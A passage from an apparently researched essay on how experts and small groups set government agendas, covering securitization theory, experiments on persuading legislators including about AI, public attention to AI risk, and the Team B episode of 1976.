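Leaders could have made a similar move on climate change in the early years of the war on terror, but they declined to. McDonald compared how the United States, Britain and Australia treated terrorism and climate change after September 2001. Bush introduced the 2002 National Security Strategy with a promise to use every available tool against terrorism, but the strategy mentioned climate change only in passing. Britain's 2003 defence white paper left it out, as did Australia's defence update of the same year, which gave terrorism a whole chapter. Because leaders did not present climate change as a threat, the public had no chance to accept or reject that claim.

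Politicians made the claim later. The Biden administration's 2022 security strategy called climate change potentially existential, and Australians in a 2019 poll ranked it as a more serious threat than terrorism. By then the claim had a speaker and much of an audience, but no government in the three countries had taken an exceptional measure as drastic as banning the trade in fossil fuels.

McDonald considers several explanations for why the Bush administration responded more forcefully to terrorism than to climate change. Terrorist attacks are sudden and have identifiable culprits, while climate change does its damage gradually and through many intermediate causes. A government can invade another country with a few allies, but it can't stop global warming alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that Americans expected quick benefits from fighting terrorism and few from cutting emissions.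 McDonald gives most weight to the leaders' ideology. The administration accepted the enormous cost of war and occupation, yet it treated higher fuel prices as a threat to the American way of life.

He infers much of the leaders' ideology from the choices he wants it to explain, which weakens his argument. Leaders with different beliefs would probably also have responded forcefully to attacks that killed almost 3,000 people in one morning, though perhaps not by invading Iraq.

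A comparison between AIDS and climate change suggests that the price of the remedy mattered at least as much as leaders' beliefs. Gore had urged action on climate change since the 1980s and was vice-president when the administration declared AIDS a security threat. The same administration signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions but never sent it to the Senate. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty if it exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Action on AIDS cost $254 million and required nothing from motorists or energy companies.

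Sjöstedt proposes another factor, a country's view of itself, in *Ideas, identities and internalization* (2013). She thinks an idea takes hold only if it suits that view, however widely advocates spread it. Helping African governments survive an epidemic fitted America's view of itself as a builder of democracies, but higher petrol prices did not. The explanation is plausible but, like the multiple streams framework, hard to disprove, because a country has many views of itself.

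### Do security frames help campaigners?

Advocates often assume that calling a problem a security threat will make governments act. Duygulu Elcim (2015), in *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting*, tested this on 38 international campaigns about the environment, health, human rights and humanitarian problems. She recorded whether each campaign used a security frame and how well it did at getting onto the agenda, winning political commitments and having governments carry them out. She compared nine campaigns more closely, including those on AIDS, maternal deaths, landmines and child soldiers. She also used interviews and the campaigners' publications to study the campaign against conflict diamonds, which rebel groups sold to pay for wars.

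She found that security frames were no more powerful than other frames and, like them, needed favourable circumstances to succeed. Campaigners used several frames at once, partly to attract allies, and chose them according to their expertise and experience. They did not always aim the security frame at governments.

The diamond campaign also shows how a security frame can narrow a problem. Governments and the diamond industry agreed on a certification scheme, the Kimberley Process, that defined conflict diamonds by their link to rebel movements, which left out abuses by governments. After Zimbabwe's security forces killed miners in the Marange diamond fields in 2008, campaigners tried to shift attention to human rights, but the security frame was already built into the scheme. Duygulu Elcim suggests that an audience may like a security frame because of the concerns it leaves out.

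Her sample is large for this field, but most of the campaigns in it worked from outside government. An adviser who speaks to a president in private may find the word "security" more useful, since it can bring the issue to officials with more money and fewer critics. Her results undermine the general claim that security frames work, but they don't settle whether these frames work for insiders.

### Visions of the future

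Speeches about threats also draw on wider ideas of what technology will do to society. The science scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2015) calls these **sociotechnical imaginaries**, which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Because an imaginary must be "institutionally stabilized", a prediction in one person's essay doesn't count as one until institutions build it into their plans, budgets or laws.

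Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use the idea to compare views of AI risk in one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group, expects AI that surpasses humans to wipe out humanity unless governments stop or strictly control its development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects faster technological progress to bring abundance and sees regulation as the danger. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harms such as discrimination, argues that AI will entrench existing inequality unless the affected communities gain power over it.

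Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the camp's remedy, which makes other policies look pointless. They find similar assumptions in laws and government strategies but acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers. One text can't represent a whole camp, and a resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't show that anyone copied the manifesto. On the four tests, they have found possible uptake but haven't traced access.

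### Disputes over the theories

Critics of securitization theory complain that the Copenhagen School never specified the audience. It could be the voters, a parliament or a few generals, and its acceptance could mean active support or only silence. In his study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Paul Roe showed that the choice of audience matters, because Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but obtained Parliament's formal consent. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, recommends looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement allows the speaker to act. In secret decisions, this may be the president alone.

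McDonald replies that no general definition of the audience is necessary, because researchers can identify the audience in each case. This is reasonable as long as they do so before looking at the outcome.

A second complaint is that the Copenhagen School overrates speech. Balzacq argues that many security problems develop with little public talk, through the routine work and tools of officials. A border agency that starts to screen travellers from certain countries treats them as a danger whether or not a minister says so. Research on COVID-19 that McDonald cites suggests that governments can take exceptional measures without first persuading people of an existential threat. Defenders answer that researchers can study words and practices together, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that many already do. But if any routine can count as securitization, it becomes hard to say when securitization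 has happened. Still, an investigator who reads only speeches would overlook a small group that changes a screening rule or an intelligence category from inside an agency.

Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by states' pursuit of power, doubt that experts change much. Leaders pick experts who already agree with them, and they may also help create the experts' consensus, because governments fund and promote the specialists whose advice they like. Haas concedes part of this. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived at best. In the same journal issue as Haas's article, G. John Ikenberry found that British and American economists could shape the settlement after the Second World War only on matters removed from everyday politics.

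Haas replies that power can't explain a choice when leaders don't know which choice would serve their power. To separate the influence of experts from that of power, he and his contributors compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they weren't. The comparison between countries helps but isn't conclusive, because experts may be most active where governments already want their advice.

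Most securitization scholars who say that people construct threats do not deny that the dangers are real, though some readers think they do. AIDS, for example, was killing millions of people whatever American officials called it. These scholars study how a danger comes to count as a security issue, which depends only partly on how much harm it does. McDonald calls climate change a more fundamental threat to life than terrorism, which he could not do if he thought all threats were equally imaginary. Rita Floyd argues that securitization can be morally right when a threat is urgent. If she is correct, a government may have been right to fear something even if a small group persuaded it to.

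## Experiments and statistics on what moves policymakers' attention

Theories about agendas and threats don't show how often anyone persuades an official. Researchers can measure this by sending a message to randomly chosen officials and comparing them with officials who don't receive it. If the groups are large, random selection makes them roughly alike in other respects, so the message probably caused any difference too large to be due to chance.

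Experiments and statistical studies have to address narrower questions. Researchers can't randomise what a president hears about a rival's missiles, so they work mostly with state legislators and ordinary citizens, who rarely make decisions about such threats. They also need outcomes that happen often enough to count. These are usually small acts, such as a click or a tweet, that fall far short of a change in a government's priorities.

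### Emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether legislators respond as well to stories about AI as to expert information. In late 2021, they and a think tank that specialises in AI emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

The experiment used six versions of the email, combining three kinds of content with two themes. Some offices received a story, some received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's ethical and social effects. One story described growing competition between the United States and China, and another described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a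 webinar that December.

An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28 percent higher among offices that received expert information and 34 percent higher among those that received a story. The two themes did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff found this among legislators of both parties. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

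How many extra responses these percentages represent depends on how many offices responded to the control email. Emails to legislators generally get few responses. When Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI that same December, 129 took part, or under 2 percent. Clicking a link takes less effort than answering a survey, so the email experiment may have had a higher response rate.

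The table assumes that Schiff and Schiff divided the offices equally, with about 2,430 for each kind of content. It shows what their two increases would mean at three hypothetical engagement rates in the control group.

| Control offices that engage | Control group | Expert information (+28%) | Story (+34%) | Extra offices per 1,000 stories sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 31 | 33 | 3 |
| 5% | 122 | 156 | 163 | 17 |
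| 20% | 487 | 623 | 652 | 68 |

At a rate of 1 percent, the same 34 percent increase is about eight offices nationwide, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. At 20 percent it is 165 offices, which is too many to plausibly be chance. The gap between stories and expert information could be chance in every row. The experiment therefore supports the view that stories do about as well as expert information, but not that they do better.

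Comparison with the control email may also exaggerate the effect of both the stories and the fact sheets, because the control linked to a think tank's home page, which few people are curious about. And the person who clicked may have been an assistant who never mentioned AI to the legislator.

A message can also attract more attention without leading more people to follow up. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial of emails to state legislators about adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse. Legislators opened the first email 42.6 percent more often when it combined figures for their own state with the economic costs than when it gave the state figures alone. But the local and economic data made no difference to how many clicked on the policy brief or asked to consult a researcher.

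The sender may matter as well as the content. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports five randomised trials, each using between 5,946 and 11,212 emails with fact sheets on drug use and recovery. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender told a story about their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. A group with no famous experts can include such stories as easily as a large institution can.

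### Briefings in person

In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, became an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature, which had agreed to let him run an experiment. He describes it in Grossmann's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, each of whom heard about four bills he had picked at random. Each briefing was a one-page report and a short conversation. Zelizer then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored, meaning they publicly added their names in support.

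Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports that legislators were 60 percent more likely to support a bill after a briefing. Nearly 10 percent of legislators cosponsored the average veterans' bill, according to Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, and the briefings added about 5 percentage points, or about one more cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed.

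The content of the briefing mattered, as well as the attention. Zelizer pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, and legislators who heard about it became less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill. The briefings also widened disagreement, because they won over legislators who already leaned towards a bill but not those who leaned against it. If secret briefings on a foreign threat work similarly, they will more often turn a sympathetic minister into an active ally than convert a sceptic.

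In 2016 Zelizer ran a second experiment to see whether the effect spread between pairs of legislators who shared an office suite, where their assistants talked all day. Pooling the two years, he estimated that the effect on the office-mate was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the legislator he had briefed. He doubts that this would hold for contested issues, on which legislators already know more. Veterans' bills were popular but obscure, which made it easy to follow a colleague.

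Christian Fong found something similar in the US Congress, as he explains on Grossmann's podcast. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because somebody had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session on the committee's issues. That is a small share of hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already voted together 73 percent of the time, which left little disagreement to remove. Fong did not assign the seats at random, but because the changes came mid-session, no election was changing everything else at once. His result suggests that one member of a group on the right committee can influence people the group never meets.

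Camp and colleagues ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending bills. In the first, a disabled veteran from outside the legislature who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some members of a Southern legislature in person, while a staffer for the veterans' caucus gave the same information to others. Legislators assigned to the staffer cosponsored 26.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for those assigned to the campaigner and 16.3 percent for the control group.

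This experiment on its own doesn't establish that the staffer persuaded anybody or did better than the campaigner, so it isn't strong evidence that the same facts persuade only when they come from an insider. By chance, the staffer had received more than his share of two bills that were popular anyway. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, his effect shrank from 10.4 points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, and researchers usually want an effect to be about twice as large before they rule out luck. The campaigner's effect was -1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

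The earlier trial found an effect of about the same size, which gives the staffer's result some support. But the two trials aren't fully independent, because Camp and colleagues say the same staffer took part in both. Zelizer told Grossmann that he gave the briefings himself, so the staffer seems to have been a researcher testing a hypothesis, who may have briefed with unusual care.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about student aid and building grants and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone did, whether or not they received the research. In the second experiment, support appeared in six of 210 cases in the control group and three of 210 in the group that got the lobbyist's report. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted. With so few tweets, only a large effect would have been detectable.

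Other trials that Camp and colleagues cite suggest that the setting matters. In one, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to the staff in the capitol building. In another, a phone call from an interest group's employee made no difference, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

The most important limit of these experiments as evidence about agenda-setting is their timing. The bills already existed and several were heading for a vote, so the legislature was already paying attention to the subject. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft a bill or win over the few people who decide whether it goes forward. Kingdon's account of "softening up" implies the same. The failure of four late appeals therefore doesn't show whether an early one would have worked.

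### Does the public lead Congress?

If officials take up whatever the public is talking about, small groups explain less of how priorities are set. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this for AI. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI from January 2017 to December 2019, along with all 1,477 tweets on AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to sort these into an innovation frame, which stresses economic growth, an ethics frame, which stresses risks such as bias, and a competition frame, which stresses the contest with China.

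Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. In models of this kind, "led" has a narrow meaning. One series leads another if its past values help to predict the other's next value, even after allowing for the other's own past. Schiff's second model predicts the number of congressional tweets in a given week, C(t), from the two previous weeks of tweets by Congress (C), tweets by the public (P) and newspaper articles (N):

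C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

If p₁ and p₂ were zero, last week's public tweets would not help predict this week's congressional tweets. Schiff estimated that the public's tweets accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress's tweets accounted for none of the variation in the public's attention.

This still does not show that the public caused Congress to pay attention. If a company released an impressive AI system on a Monday, engineers might tweet about it that afternoon and congressional staff might turn to it ten days later. The public would then lead Congress in the model even if no staffer had read the tweets. Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out focusing events like this, though he doubts that many outside influences reach Congress except through the public and the press.

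Schiff's first model is weaker evidence of direction because it compares the two series within the same week. When public tweets were one standard deviation above normal, there were about 1.5 more congressional tweets that week, a 22.4 percent increase on a baseline of 6.7. When congressional tweets were one standard deviation above normal, there were only 2.4 percent more public tweets. Schiff interprets this asymmetry as evidence that influence runs mostly one way. But the two relationships had similar p-values (0.003 and 0.002), as one would expect if they were one correlation measured from both ends. The percentages probably differ because the handful of congressional tweets varies proportionally much more than the 31,000 public ones.

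The evidence that ethics and innovation differ is also weak. A busy week on innovation went with a 20 percent rise in Congress's tweets on that theme, and a busy week on ethics went with a 13 percent rise. Only the innovation result passed the usual test for statistical significance, but there were too few congressional tweets to show that the two effects differ. The estimate for competition was close to zero.

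Over the three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Competition grew from nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI tweets. Something other than the general public was probably drawing Congress's attention to both subjects. Small groups may have done so, with academics and campaigners promoting ethics and defence specialists promoting competition. But the ethics frame also rose from about 70 percent of New York Times articles on AI to more than 90 percent, and Schiff did not measure what experts or advocacy groups were doing.

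Across many subjects, the public's influence looks weaker. Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019) carried out a similar analysis of tweets on 100 policy topics. Schiff reads their results as showing that the general public did not lead Congress, but that attentive citizens, including supporters of the legislators' own parties, did to a modest extent. He considers this partly at odds with his finding on AI. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because the people who used the hashtag #AI in 2017 probably included many engineers, investors and enthusiasts, and so may have resembled the attentive citizens in Barberá and colleagues' study.

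Tweets are also a weak measure of attention. The 1,477 tweets in three years come to less than one a year for each of the 535 voting members of Congress. A senator can tweet about AI without giving it any staff time or money, and an official who works on it every day in a classified programme will not tweet about it.

### Choosing the field in which an issue lands

Researchers can use surveys to learn what legislators think before anyone has organised them into camps. In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 65 percent of the 129 state legislators who responded, from 44 states, thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two views, 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and the rest thought these risks would not be too difficult to address. The parties disagreed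 more about remedies, with two-thirds of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

With 129 respondents, figures like these could be off by 8 or 9 points through chance alone. The sample was fairly similar to the whole population of legislators in sex and tenure, though Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. But 98 percent of those invited did not reply, and the legislators who did probably care more about AI than those who did not.

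Jacobson and colleagues also used hearings, testimony and votes on four sets of laws passed between 2019 and 2022 to study how subsystem shopping, or choosing an established policy field for a new issue, works in practice. Unlike venue shopping, it can leave the issue with the same legislature but lead members to see it as a matter of, say, education instead of policing, and so bring different loyalties and allies to it.

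Jacobson and colleagues' clearest comparison comes from Colorado. In 2021 its legislature debated a bill on insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for exemptions, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature considered a stricter measure on facial recognition, which paused new purchases by the police and public schools. Some Republicans who had fiercely opposed the insurance bill supported it. Jacobson and colleagues think that including schools helped take the issue out of the usual partisan fight over crime.

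But the two bills differed in many other ways. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, while none had testified on insurance. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The bill also restricted public bodies but not private firms. Four cases are too few to say how much the choice of field contributed.

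In 2019, Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill on the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. Supporters at first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the existing bail system was unfair too. Chaney and his allies then dropped the demand that the software be free of bias and asked only that the public be able to inspect it. They also presented the bill as being about how government uses technology. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid programme, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The bill passed unanimously.

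Jeff Clayton did the most to help Chaney and took a central part in drafting and amending the bill. He ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of companies that insure bail and lose business if courts release more people without it. Some of those involved may have sincerely worried about secret algorithms, but Clayton had a financial stake. A campaign with a well-chosen frame and wording that ends up in the law can therefore look like the work of a group with shared ideas even when a threatened industry is behind much of it.

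Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only bills that passed. Sponsors of failed bills may have chosen their policy field just as cleverly. The cases do support the narrower claim that an early group can get a weak rule adopted while nobody has taken sides, and may then meet resistance when it asks for a strong one. In 2019 an Illinois bill that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews went through committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race drew opposition from a bloc of Republicans.

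### Which AI risks move the public

Some groups try to reach officials through the public, so they need to know which warnings people will act on. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported a preregistered randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On the index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

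The top theme scored exactly 100, so the scores are presumably relative to it. A score of 14 then doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, or that the environmental message was seven times as persuasive. As with the emails to legislators, the size of the gap depends on how many people acted at all.

The lab wanted the results for campaigning, and its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their donors could use immediately. But preregistration limits the freedom to pick flattering results, and few campaigners would have hoped to find that extinction warnings work worst.

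*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar result from a message test with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the weakest theme and jobs and children were the strongest. It offers three explanations from psychology: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Jobs ranked near the top in this test but in the middle of the other, perhaps because willingness to act differs from concern or because the two groups of respondents differed.

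Some critics worry instead that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

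This is good evidence against the claim that the public has a fixed supply of worry, at least over the few minutes that such experiments last. It does not show whether the problems compete for space on an official agenda. A citizen can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose a subject. If extinction warnings crowd out other problems, this is more likely to happen in committees, where an experiment on citizens could not detect it.

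The source of a warning seems to matter little to the public. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation about as much whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Legislators may be more careful about sources, as the trials with lobbyists hint, because they deal with the same people repeatedly and trusting the wrong one can hurt them.

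These results are most useful to a group that needs crowds, petitions or votes. They are much less informative about campaigns that brief legislators on AI in person, because a frame that fails to worry most of the public may still alarm the minister responsible for preventing catastrophes.

### How large a committed minority has to be

People who argue that small groups can change history often cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, reported in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people up and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They then switched partners, and after some rounds the whole group was using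 one name.

The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name. Groups with less than about 25 percent confederates kept their old habit, but when the share reached about 25 percent, most of the others switched to the new name.

A simple calculation shows why a threshold appears. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used. If 15 percent of the group always uses the new name, an ordinary member will meet seven or more of its users in 12 rounds about once in 1,500 tries. If the share is 25 percent, this happens about once in 70 tries. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes the next switch more likely. Below the threshold, people who switch return to the old name before enough others join them. Centola and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the setting, and in their model it is higher for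 people with longer memories.

A quarter of a 24-member cabinet would be six ministers, but there is no reason to expect that number to matter. The players in the experiment did not care which name won and were all paid to agree, so they lost nothing by giving way. A finance minister who gives way on a new weapons programme loses money for something else and faces objections from their own department. The players also met at random as equals and could not argue or appeal to anyone above them. The confederates could not be dismissed for being stubborn, as a minister can.

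A policy can change even if the cabinet's habits don't. Where a president or prime minister has the last word, an adviser who persuades the leader may need no other allies, while a third of the cabinet can argue for the same policy for years without success if the leader isn't persuaded.

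## Archives on advisers and outside experts: the Soviet threat, 1976 to 1980

In 1976 several American experts who thought their government was underestimating the Soviet Union failed to convince Jimmy Carter, so they spent the next four years making their case to the press and the Senate. Within Carter's administration, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, competed to define the Soviet threat. The American government has since released many of the relevant papers, so historians can compare what the participants wrote at the time with what they claimed later.

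### The choice of Team B

Each year the CIA and the other intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, thought these estimates understated the threat. On 8 August that year its chairman gave President Ford a letter about the estimates, according to *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a State Department collection of documents. That morning Henry Kissinger had told Ford that the board was overdoing the issue a bit but that the estimates could be improved.

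The board wanted outsiders to analyse the agencies' secret data and see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, then director of the CIA, put the board off by suggesting that it first examine an estimate already under way. It did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. On 26 May an official sent Bush a note asking for permission to send out the ground rules, and Bush wrote "Let her fly!! OK." on it.

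*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes three outside panels. Board members helped to choose the panellists. Two panels dealt with technical questions. The third, on Soviet objectives, is the one people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had drafted a basic statement of American Cold War strategy in 1950, and Paul Wolfowitz, who later argued for invading Iraq.

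Pipes's panel acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had "deliberately selected" analysts with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The Senate committee concluded that this had predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed, arguing that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to ask people who had doubted them. His argument is a good defence of the panel as a critic. But the members' agreement is weak evidence about the Soviet threat, because the organisers had chosen them for their sombre view of it.

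### Reading intentions from weapons and doctrine

The agencies relied mainly on satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which are good for counting missiles but reveal little about why a country builds them. Pipes's panel thought the agencies' analysts had filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Since Americans regarded nuclear war as suicide, the analysts inferred that Soviet missiles were for deterrence.

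The panel began instead with Soviet military doctrine, Russian history and what Soviet leaders told their own party, and used these to interpret the weapons. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on underground command posts and shelters for workers. The panel thought this made sense only if the leaders meant to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war.

The agencies' record gave the panel some justification. In the mid-1960s the agencies had judged that the Soviet Union did not aim to match the United States in long-range missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop pointed out that they later said the Soviet Union was unlikely to go much beyond the American number, but it did.

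The panel's method had a weakness of its own, because a government that feared attack would also build shelters. The panel considered whether fear explained Soviet behavior but rejected the idea, arguing that Russia had probably invaded others more often than it had been invaded. Once the panel was confident of Soviet aims, it could interpret even missing evidence as support. The Soviet Union had spent years looking for ways to detect American submarines other than by sound, but no working system had appeared. The panel found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have secretly deployed one. It didn't claim to know this, and it asked for a review by neutral scientists. But if a hypothesis gains support whether or not a weapon appears, looking for the weapon can't serve as a hoop test, which must be able to rule a hypothesis out.

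The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted global dominance, sought nuclear superiority and believed that they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983. The panel wrote its report in twelve weeks, which its members admitted was not enough time.

### The claims and the later evidence

Some of the panel's judgements about weapons proved wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than it thought targets in Europe and Asia required, and warned that the aircraft could reach the United States. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who reviewed the agency's record for its *Watching the Bear*, reports that the Soviet Union eventually deployed the Backfire for regional missions. He says the panel was also mistaken to fear that the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, might be able to shoot down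 ballistic missiles.

Garthoff agrees that the estimates suffered from mirror-imaging, though not only the kind the panel described. American analysts cared most about weapons that could hit the United States, so for years they underestimated the forces Moscow aimed at its neighbours. The panel made a similar mistake about the Backfire bomber.

Opinion on the exercise as a whole is still divided. The encyclopedia entry *Team B* gives Garthoff's verdict that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. It also quotes a defender who concedes that the panel made mistakes but thinks Russian sources have shown it to be right on every key issue. The two sides may be judging partly different claims. Garthoff writes that Soviet plans called for an all-out offensive in Europe if war came, which fits the panel's account of doctrine. But Soviet planners, like NATO's, assumed that the other side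 would start the war, so the plans are weak evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to start one.

### The leak

Bush and the board's chairman had ordered secrecy, but details reached the press before the end of 1976. On 26 December the New York Times carried the claim that the panel had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee called this incorrect and could not establish who had leaked the material. In a cover note to the estimate, the CIA denied that pressure from Team B had shaped its judgements, but the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with changing how the agency evaluated the Soviet threat.

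The CIA's denial isn't conclusive, because the agency had its independence to protect, but the sequence of events partly supports it. In their estimate of November 1975, finished before the panel existed, the agencies had already asked whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of nuclear superiority. The panel's views weren't new either, since Air Force intelligence had been saying much the same in dissenting footnotes since 1960. That year it warned that the next 24 months were critical because the Soviet Union might force the United States to choose between war and retreat, but when the crisis came in Cuba in 1962, the Soviet Union retreated.

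Team B gave this old minority view more prestige and eventually a public audience. The CIA unintentionally helped by sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known authorities. Moynihan thought that by February 1978 the panel's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in official Washington.

### Nitze and the treaty

Nitze meanwhile made a related argument, which a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior* calls *The Nitze Scenario*. In this scenario, the Soviet Union destroys most American land-based missiles but spares the cities. The president can still hit Soviet cities from submarines and bombers, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities, so he gives in. Nitze thought such a war unlikely, but he worried that Moscow would take more risks around the world because both sides would know how the war would end.

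The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that a lead in missiles is useful only if a nuclear war stays confined to military targets. Because nobody can count on that limit, he argued, fear of devastation deters leaders. Nitze thought it made a great difference whether a war killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans or the reverse. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, did not, and he considered the estimates too uncertain to tell the two cases apart.

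On 26 July 1976 Nitze joined a group of advisers who met Carter, then the Democratic candidate, at his mother's house in Plains, Georgia. Nitze wanted a senior post under the next Democratic president, but he contradicted most of the room, saying that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Others objected that he was assuming the worst about Soviet civil defence. Carter asked him for a paper, but Nitze left it at a campaign aide's home and Carter never received it. Brown later recalled that he suggested Nitze for a high Pentagon job and that Carter refused because of the meeting in Plains. Jacobs recommends looking for cases where belief and interest diverge, and Nitze's conduct at that meeting is a clear one. His later attacks are harder to interpret, because by then he also had a grudge.

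After the election, Nitze worked through the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of former officials who campaigned for higher defence spending. The committee came to focus on opposing SALT II, a treaty Carter was negotiating to put equal limits on the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. Nitze objected that the treaty would leave the Soviet Union with about 300 very large missiles of a kind the United States didn't have. He also thought a modest treaty would make Congress less willing to pay for new weapons.

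The first fight was over Carter's choice of negotiator, Paul Warnke, a former colleague of Nitze's who favoured mutual restraint. In early 1977 Nitze testified against Warnke and seemed to suggest that he himself was the better American. The Senate confirmed Warnke by 58 votes to 40, but a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so 34 votes would be enough to defeat one. Platt (1982) argues in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that the vote showed Carter and Congress how much opposition a treaty would face.

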